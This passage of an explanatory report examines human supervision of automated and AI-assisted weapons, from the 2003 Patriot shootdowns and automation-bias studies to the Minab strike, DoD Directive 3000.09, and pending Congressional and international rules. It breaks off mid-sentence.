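On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The Patriot system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply from the aircraft's transponder. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

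The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) attributes the accident to a long series of failures. Patriot's computer used very broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles, based on missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's encrypted IFF had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery couldn't check for the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it.

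The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a cause, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that it fired automatically. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and knew little about which aircraft were nearby. FlightGlobal reported that the operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks.

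The crew had a hostile symbol and a missing IFF reply, but their check was weaker than it looked because the computer had used the missing reply to help classify the aircraft as hostile. If they treated the symbol and the missing reply as separate warnings, they counted the same evidence twice.

If the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have survived, because the system would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and if a real missile had been coming, it might have killed them while they waited. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

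The British inquiry recommended research into why the Tornado's IFF failed and better coordination of airspace. A senior RAF commander added that every aircraft should test its IFF with a controller after take-off and that a cockpit warning should alert the crew if it fails.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot commanders wanted a second check before each shot. Hawley says they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone readied a launcher.

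On 2 April, a Patriot battery in central Iraq reported an incoming missile, and a second battery soon did too. The officer in charge at their command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so making a launcher ready was enough to make it fire. There was no ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The Patriot interceptor turned on its own seeker as it approached the spot, found a Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

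Central Command's published summary differs somewhat. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that, according to the summary, both batteries and the command centre mistook the jet for a missile, and the centre then ordered the launch of two interceptors. In the passage quoted by NBC News's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's account. On either account, Patriot would not have fired without someone's order. If Hawley is right, the officer did not realise that he was approving an attack.

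The second battery's report made everyone more confident. If each battery sees a false missile once in every 1,000 scans and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same scan only once in a million. But if the same interference affects both, they could both be wrong almost once in 1,000 scans, and the second report adds very little evidence.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair. Central Command said it had decided against disciplinary action.

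### Why a rare error matters

Patriot did well against its intended targets in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that none caused damage or deaths.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same month, so Patriot's two mistaken attacks amounted to only one for every 20,500 missions. But because there were so few real missiles to shoot at, those two attacks made up 18% of its 11 engagements. A crew trained to trust Patriot because it nearly always classified aircraft correctly would have been badly misled about how often it was right when it identified a target to fire on.

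The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's "largely automatic" operation suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing the military's identification friend or foe (IFF) capability, which had performed badly in exercises for years.

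After the second shootdown, the Air Force went further and barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This was safer for pilots, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile may land before permission arrives. The order effectively took Patriot out of the war, and luckily Iraq fired no more missiles at it.

### Training people to do nothing, then everything

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how to keep crews vigilant during "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned the Army about this problem in a 1992 paper, and an investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

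Hawley argues that automation makes the operator's job harder to learn. A person who fires missiles manually gets constant practice, while a supervisor mostly watches and must then notice a rare mistake, work out what the computer is doing and correct it within seconds. This takes a deep understanding of the system. But after 1991 the Army reduced its crews' experience and training. Crews practised set drills that they could pass without questioning what Patriot displayed. Hawley says that with an inadequately trained crew, Patriot is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is in.

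The Army has since added checks before firing and teaches crews to question Patriot's classifications. But when Hawley wrote in 2017, training was not much longer, soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became highly skilled, and operators still made similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script.

*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the military buys software. Contractors often settle the design before operators try it, and changing it after that costs too much. Hawley recalled an early Patriot control so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

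### Do people trust the machine too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. Some then received advice, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer.

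People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. People also relied on the advice more when the task was harder or when the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake, so the findings may not apply to soldiers. Still, the results suggest that a short training course could be worse than no training if it teaches operators what a system can do but not how it fails.

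Trent Victor and colleagues, in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), had 76 people supervise a car on a test track for 30 minutes. The car drove almost perfectly, then failed to respond to a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but the drivers didn't realize in time that they had to act.

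Attention monitoring such as Tesla's is seriously limited because it can detect where a driver is looking but not whether she expects the car to brake.

Drivers who have stopped watching the road take longer to resume control. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control at 70 mph when they felt ready. They typically took about 4.6 seconds if they had been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds if they had been reading. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds, in which a car at that speed travels half a mile. There was no emergency, so these drivers could take their time, but the range is still a problem for designers. The UN's level 3 rules normally allow ten seconds, which would be plenty for most drivers but far too little for a few.

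On real roads, drivers pay less attention as they get used to partial automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT studied volunteers who drove a Volvo with partial automation for a month. By the end, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone. In a later study by the institute, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They got better at responding before the warnings escalated but did not become less distracted. Both samples were small, and Tesla has since changed its monitoring.

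### Approving a computer's list

A person who approves targets that a computer suggests is in the loop and usually has more time than a Patriot crew, but may have a great many targets to review.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's military had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told them that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people and that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. They also said that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man.

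Israel's military acknowledges that analysts used Lavender. It calls the system "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", says people make the decisions, and rejects the reported figures as baseless. The Cove, an Australian Army professional forum, notes that the time spent on each name, the error rate and the number of targets are still disputed.

If the reported figures are right, one officer could have approved all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks, and about 3,700 of them would have been mistakes. Checking that a target is a man would catch very few of these. An officer who spent 20 minutes on each name and looked at other intelligence could catch many more, but the whole list would take more than 12,000 hours. The time spent on each name therefore matters much more than whether a person approved it.

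### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that the US military had still not officially accepted responsibility when Central Command later tightened its targeting procedures.

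The role of AI is much less certain. In September, Bloomberg reported that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, had recommended the site. Its sources were officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, who also blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's (2026) *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a partisan newsletter, summarised this account. Its headline overstates the case, because the officials named several causes and the Pentagon has published no finding. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that Pentagon investigators began interviewing service members in March, but that the results had not been released.

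David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since American forces normally require this for planned missile strikes. But we can't infer from this how long that person had, or whether anyone compared the recommendation with a recent picture of the site. If the images were out of date, a careful officer looking at them could have made the same mistake, and so could an officer planning the strike without AI.

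The deadly strike on a school in Iran has made people doubt that human approval is enough. In March a Ukrainian drone developer called it a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). In September witnesses told Congress that approval might not give people real control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

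In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) expects human supervision to get worse with agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. If a commander asks such an agent which of several trucks is carrying a hostage, the agent chooses which cameras to use, which reports to rely on and how to resolve contradictions between them before answering. The commander can reject the answer, but the agent has already made most of the judgements behind it.

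Davidovic concludes that militaries can't justifiably use such agents to combine intelligence or manage battles when lives are at stake. Her conclusion seems too strong if the agent also shows its sources and somebody has time to check them. But militaries want these agents mainly for their speed, and thorough checking would give up much of it. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far militaries have got with the agents.

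### People make these mistakes too

In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but sailors told their captain that it was descending towards them, as an attacking aircraft might. Better displays or a computer that blocked the ship from firing at a climbing airliner might have prevented the error.

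The Navy made a similar mistake in December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea from Houthi drones and missiles when its captain ordered an attack on what he thought was a cruise missile. It was an American F/A-18, whose crew ejected just in time. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes faults similar to those Patriot crews faced. The cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was not working properly, and the sailors on duty didn't know. Its data link had kept failing. Calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. The Navy's investigators still held the captain responsible because they found that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting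 faults in Aegis.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a mistake that involved far less automation. In 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a battle. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was close, and his snipers and machine-gunners reported seeing them. He authorised his men to fire, but they hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

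Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but he would still leave the decision to a person. He argues that software can't judge intentions in close combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. This is a good argument against using today's software on a city street, but it is weaker at sea or high in the air, where Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work.

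### When supervision is worth having

A supervisor adds safety only if she rejects a larger share of the machine's mistakes than of its correct decisions. In its 11 engagements in 2003, Patriot attacked nine missiles correctly and two aircraft by mistake. If a well-informed supervisor had stopped 80% of the mistaken attacks and 10% of the correct ones, she would on average have saved 1.6 aircraft and let through 0.9 missiles. A supervisor who knew only what Patriot displayed might have stopped 10% of both, saving 0.2 aircraft and letting through the same 0.9 missiles.

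Even the better supervisor might not be worth having if the missiles were dangerous enough. In 1991 a software error prevented a Patriot from intercepting a Scud, which hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The two aircraft lost in 2003 carried three men. Most missiles do far less damage than that Scud, but the difference in deaths shows why an army might reasonably use automatic fire against a large missile attack and require approval when many of its own aircraft are flying.

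People need information from outside a machine to supervise it well. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had such information in 1983, when a new warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. He thought a real attack would involve many more, and ground radars didn't confirm the launch, so he correctly reported a false alarm. The Tornado's crew might have survived if the Patriot battery had been able to ask its headquarters about friendly aircraft.

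Supervisors also need enough time to use that information, and few enough decisions to think about each one. The Cove proposes that before an AI-recommended strike, a legal officer ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". It would also require a second person to approve the riskiest strikes. These checks are sensible, but they may not fit into the 90 seconds a commander has in The Cove's scenario.

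A supervisor must be able to refuse, and others must be able to tell her she is wrong. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames the Gettysburg shootdown partly on a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for sailors speaking up when they see a mistake. It also blames a lack of training with the rest of the carrier's group, with which the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days.

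Hawley gives air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks as examples of organisations where people stay wary even when nothing has gone wrong for a long time. Their staff are carefully trained, practise difficult cases and learn from small errors. Car makers can't expect the same from millions of customers who bought partial automation to make driving less tiring.

Machines can also check people's decisions. Since Minab, Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence before a strike. This could identify a school that a tired analyst missed, provided the software has newer or better information than the analyst did.

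## Does United States policy require a human in the loop for weapons?

United States policy does not require a human in the loop for weapons. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The rule also does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, though most of them need approval from senior officials before the military can develop or use them. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the rule within 90 days, but no new version had become public by early December.

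NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Pentagon official who cited the same rule and said department policies included "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions." This may be a fair description of what American forces do, but the rule doesn't require it.

### What the directive covers

The rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers the design, purchase, testing and use of weapons with some autonomy, whether or not they are lethal. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, manually guided munitions such as wire-guided missiles, and mines, even though landmines fit its definition of an autonomous weapon. It would probably also exclude drones like Ukraine's fibre-optic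 ones, because a pilot steers them all the way to the target.

The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. It added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also saw it as a clarification. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, was more critical, because the revision seemed designed to help bring such weapons into the arsenal. Both views could be right, since a clearer approval process is also easier to get through.

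The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop". Its human-judgment standard comes with more definite requirements that the military test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, train the operators, and give them controls they can readily understand. But operators do not need to be in constant control. A commander who decides where, when and against what to launch a weapon may be exercising enough judgment, even if nobody approves the particular target it hits.

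### Which weapons count as autonomous?

The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The weapon can still do much by itself, such as finding and identifying possible targets, choosing when to fire and steering itself to the target. A Ukrainian drone that follows a truck after its pilot has locked onto it would be semi-autonomous. This category roughly matches what "human in the loop" means.

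An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself. Some are "operator-supervised", meaning an operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The Phalanx gun is operator-supervised in automatic mode. This category is the closest match to human on the loop.

A particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of aircraft or tank does not. One of the Air Force's new uncrewed fighters is therefore acting as a semi-autonomous weapon if a pilot picks out four enemy jets and the software decides which to shoot first. It is acting as an autonomous weapon if the pilot approves attacks on every jet of a certain type in an area. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia would also be autonomous under the American definition if Ukrainian experts are right that it was looking for propane tanks in general.

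Some cases are hard to classify because the directive doesn't define when targets stop being a specific group. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If they can drive at 30 km/h, each could be anywhere within 10 km of where it started, an area of about 314 square kilometres. A swarm that searches all of that area is looking for a type of tank, even if its commander meant to attack only the original formation.

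The policy is also lenient toward homing missiles that find their target only after launch. It counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in view when the missile's seeker turns on. The Patriot interceptor that killed Lieutenant White in 2003 shows how badly this can go wrong, because its seeker found an aircraft that nobody had meant to fire at.

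### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon?

The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pentagon's head of research must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again before troops receive it, this time with the Pentagon's head of acquisition.

In the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. By the second review, the weapon's developers must have demonstrated much of this in realistic tests and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers examine the weapon for both reviews.

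The second approval concerns operational use, which under the directive does not include tests, exercises or experiments. The military can therefore fire an autonomous weapon on a test range before the second review.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
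- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer does

The two exemptions for defensive weapons apply only when the targets are equipment, not people. The first seems to fit the automatic modes of Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx when shooting at missiles. Exempt weapons must still meet the human-judgment standard and go through testing and legal review. They skip the most senior review, even though Patriot has killed allied airmen by mistake. The need for speed explains why nobody approves each shot, but it is a weaker reason to skip a review that would happen long before the battle.

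In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials involved in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review requirements. A weapon covered by a waiver must still meet the human-judgment standard and comply with the law of war, but three senior officials no longer have to check that it does. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapons, and knows of no reports to the contrary. The Pentagon has not said so directly. The directive can't settle the matter, because it describes how to get approval but doesn't require the Pentagon to announce approvals.

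The Air Force's promise that its uncrewed fighters will not fire autonomously is stricter than the directive, which would have allowed the service to ask for approval to let them choose their own targets.

### One drone with two modes

Suppose the Army buys a small attack drone whose operator must approve every target. This is a semi-autonomous weapon, so it needs no senior review. A year later, the manufacturer offers a software update that adds an automatic mode without changing the hardware. In this mode, the operator draws a box on a map and the drone attacks any enemy armoured vehicle it finds there.

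In automatic mode, the drone is an autonomous weapon because "enemy armoured vehicles" is a type of target, not a specific group. If the operator can watch and call off an attack, the drone is operator-supervised. The Army would still need a review, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence and this drone searches for targets to attack.

The directive requires senior review of weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and of autonomous weapons that were originally less autonomous. The Army would therefore need approval before formally developing the new mode and again before giving the updated drone to troops for operations. It would need both approvals even if it kept the switch set to human approval.

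Once the officials have approved both modes, switching between them does not require another review. A commander can choose the automatic mode if the rules of engagement allow it and the approval covers the mission. A later update needs a new review if it changes the algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings so much that the old approval no longer covers them. An update that lets a drone approved for attacking tanks in open desert attack pick-up trucks in towns would almost certainly need a new review, but a fix for its battery gauge would not.

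The directive is harder to apply to a drone that arrives with its automatic mode installed but locked. Lundgren and Wood's reasoning implies that the drone is autonomous because of what it *can* do. But the directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is *intended* to do, and the exemption for such weapons also depends on intention, so the Army could argue that the drone is semi-autonomous and exempt because nobody intends to use the locked mode.

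Just Security says that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but that militaries field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Its main example is Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and, by the company's description, carry out a whole mission while an operator watches. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. If the drones are as capable as the company suggests, a person stays in the loop mainly because of a setting or a rule. But Anduril has an interest in making them sound capable, and being able to complete a mission doesn't show that a drone would choose the right targets.

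Even if the Army won its argument about the locked mode, a commander in the field could not unlock it without specific approval. The directive makes combatant commanders responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that goes beyond the exemptions without that approval. This safeguard depends partly on honest record-keeping, because the Pentagon documents which weapons are exempt through its ordinary purchasing process, and the senior officials don't review exempt weapons.

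The update would also need testing. The directive requires checks that changes to a weapon's software have not weakened its critical safety features, and the Pentagon's chief weapons tester can order extra tests of each new "operating state". A change in how a weapon moves from one state to another may require testing the whole weapon again. For this drone, the automatic mode would be a new state, and the switch would be a new way to enter it. The Army could need months or years to get permission to install the switch.

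### What if the drone loses its link?

The directive has no separate rule for lost communications, so what the drone may do depends on its mode and on what the operator has already approved.

In human-approval mode, the drone may attack only targets the operator has selected, even if jamming cuts the link. If she approved a truck ten seconds before the link was lost, the drone may continue its attack. But every weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. A drone without a link can't get that input, so it must break off if the truck has left the permitted area.

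In automatic mode, the same limits apply, but the drone need not stop just because it loses contact. If the officials approved it, the drone may keep hunting for targets inside the permitted area until its time runs out. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and it requires designers to reduce the risk that a failure leads to an unintended attack. However, it does not require them to achieve the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

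Losing the link is a bigger problem for a weapon that is exempt from senior review because an operator supervises it, such as a gun that guards an uncrewed ship. The operator of a supervised weapon must be able to end an attack even when something fails, and the directive lists a jammed link among those failures. If jamming leaves the operator unable to stop the gun, it probably no longer counts as operator-supervised. Designers could program the gun to hold fire whenever the link drops, but an enemy could then keep it from firing by jamming the link.

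A weapon that switches from human approval to automatic fire when someone jams its communications would still need a review, unless one of the exemptions covered it. The switch would put the weapon in an autonomous mode like any other.

### Is "appropriate" too vague?

The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, the United States told other governments in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on what the weapon does, how much time there is, where the fighting takes place and how the weapon might fail.

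This is a good argument against applying one rule to every weapon. A rule strict enough for planned air strikes would often make Phalanx fire too late, and loosening it to suit Phalanx would allow automatic fire in cities.

Flexible wording may also last longer. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that his team had written it to adapt to new technology. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, warned that a new policy on AI could be out of date in six months.

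Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, criticises the standard for being undefined. Without a definition, it is very hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to show that a weapon breaks the rule. The directive doesn't say, for example, whether an operator can exercise appropriate judgment with 20 seconds to approve each target and only a box around a blurred shape to look at. The officials who must verify that a weapon allows appropriate judgment also decide what "appropriate" means, and they work for the department that wants the weapon.

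The Pentagon could define the standard more precisely while keeping its flexibility. For example, it could set different minimums for missile defence and planned strikes, and require anyone approving a planned strike to see a recent picture of the target. Just Security favours a modest version of this, with tighter definitions and more worked examples instead of a new directive.

A better definition would still leave out much of the military's AI, because Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, can recommend a building as a target, and an officer can approve an attack on it with an ordinary cruise missile. That attack may not involve an autonomous weapon, although the officer may rely almost entirely on the software. Even if the Pentagon had applied the directive perfectly, it might have made no difference to the strike on the school in Minab.

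### The update due in September

Trump gave the order in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. It required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the update without publishing it. The 2023 version is the latest public text, so nobody outside the government can say what, if anything, has changed.

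The memorandum gives mixed evidence of what the president wants. It tells national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to using AI, and it blames earlier administrations for too much bureaucracy. But it also holds commanders accountable for their obligations and calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as letting people monitor a system and take corrective action. This definition is closer to human on the loop than to human in the loop. The memorandum doesn't repeat the human-judgment standard or tell the Pentagon to drop it.

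Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what changes the Pentagon was considering. He worried that it would move too fast, and that taking people out of these decisions would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz was less concerned about the update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But while commanders don't want drones that attack their own troops, they have less reason to worry about mistakes that harm people on the other side.

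Hegseth is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The directive already applies to every combatant command, so the new one would have to follow it. But the directive makes the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for review. If the new command gets the power to buy its own weapons, the Pentagon should add it to that list.

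### What would Congress change?

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. The annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 could make some of these rules law, which the Pentagon couldn't change on its own. The Senate and House began with different approaches.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the rules on AI and autonomous weapons on 10 June, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted this version, which draws mainly on a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It also uses parts of a proposal by Mark Kelly, another Democrat, who wanted to keep people in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

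| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Appropriate levels of human judgment | The same, plus "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Stopping the weapon | Clear procedures for turning functions off, and a way to deactivate AI that misbehaves | Human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe for manual control |
| Records | Technology and data that staff can audit | Records of the data and logic behind each choice of target |
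| Accidents | Monitoring after troops receive the weapon | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Senior review | Required by Pentagon policy | Required by law |
| Nuclear weapons | No separate rule | No use of AI to decide on a launch or detonation |

The House version is much shorter. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would let the Pentagon decide how to resolve most of them. That would do little to stop a defense secretary who wanted weaker rules, since he would write them.

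The Senate committee's bill would not require a human in the loop either. It calls for an operator who can supervise a weapon and stop it, which puts the human on the loop. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But the bill's requirements could be stricter than the directive's for weapons that operate out of contact. If an operator must always be able to intervene, the Army could not let its two-mode drone keep hunting after jamming cuts the link. If the operator must be able to intervene only while the link works, the bill would change much less.

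The bill repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without explaining it in detail, so it would put a vague standard into law. Its more specific requirements are probably more valuable. A record of why a weapon selected its target would help investigators after a mistaken attack, and a repository of near misses could reveal a fault before it killed anyone. According to NOTUS, the bill would also apply the human-judgment standard to planning attacks with AI, which would cover some of the software the directive leaves out.

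The new rules would rely heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) also found that the proposals in Congress left important gaps in protecting civilians.

The nuclear ban is the clearest prohibition in the Senate committee's bill. It would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, an idea that members of both parties proposed in 2023. The military could still use AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. The ban also would not guarantee that a president had good information. In 1983, the danger came from a false warning rather than a machine with the power to launch, and an AI system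 that confidently reported a nonexistent attack could be just as misleading.

The House passed its version of the defense bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared that version with the Senate committee's draft. On 8 December, the House Armed Services Committee released a final text agreed by negotiators from both chambers. Neither chamber had yet passed it, and the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026).

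The agreed text, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on autonomy in uncrewed ships and on autonomous defences against small drones. Their titles suggest that they cover particular equipment rather than human control in general. Smith concentrates on the Space Force and doesn't mention the Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons, so it is unclear whether those rules survived the negotiations. Congress has passed a defence bill every year since 1961 and will probably pass this one too. If it runs out of time, the next Congress will have to start a new bill in January.

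## What do other governments and international law require?

No treaty requires a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon. The law of war limits what such a weapon may attack and holds people responsible for the results, but governments disagree about how much human control the law requires. In November 2026, the 128 countries discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva gave themselves two more years to write an "instrument" on them, without deciding whether it would be binding.

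### What the law of war already demands

Three rules matter most. Distinction means armies may attack enemy fighters and military objects but not civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it turns out not to be.

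Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these rules in detail. The United States has never ratified it but accepts the basic principles. Article 36 requires parties to review any new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reminded governments in March that these reviews are already a legal obligation.

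Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the countries that joined it to review whether new weapons are legal, but each government reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the results. The article dates from a time when a weapon rarely changed much after an army bought it. If a software update lets a drone choose its own targets, the drone has arguably become a new weapon that needs a new review, but the article doesn't mention updates.

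### Does every attack need its own human decision?

Lawyers who think international law already requires human control can argue that proportionality depends on the circumstances at the time of the strike. Suppose a drone finds a tank parked beside a school. Whether destroying the tank justifies the risk to the children depends on what the tank is doing and how the battle is going, and the officer who launched the drone an hour earlier may have known neither. The duty to call off an attack also seems to assume that someone can do so.

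Lawyers on the other side reply that the law doesn't prescribe a method. It also doesn't define an attack as a single shot, so a commander who sends ten drones against a column of tanks may be making one attack and one decision. Gunners have long fired at places they can't see. A commander can also make most of the judgement in advance, for example by sending the drones to a stretch of desert with no civilians in it.

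The second reading fits the law better, but it justifies only searches whose effects the commander can predict. Suppose a drone's software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. If the drone passes 50 civilian vehicles, the chance that it mistakes at least one of them is

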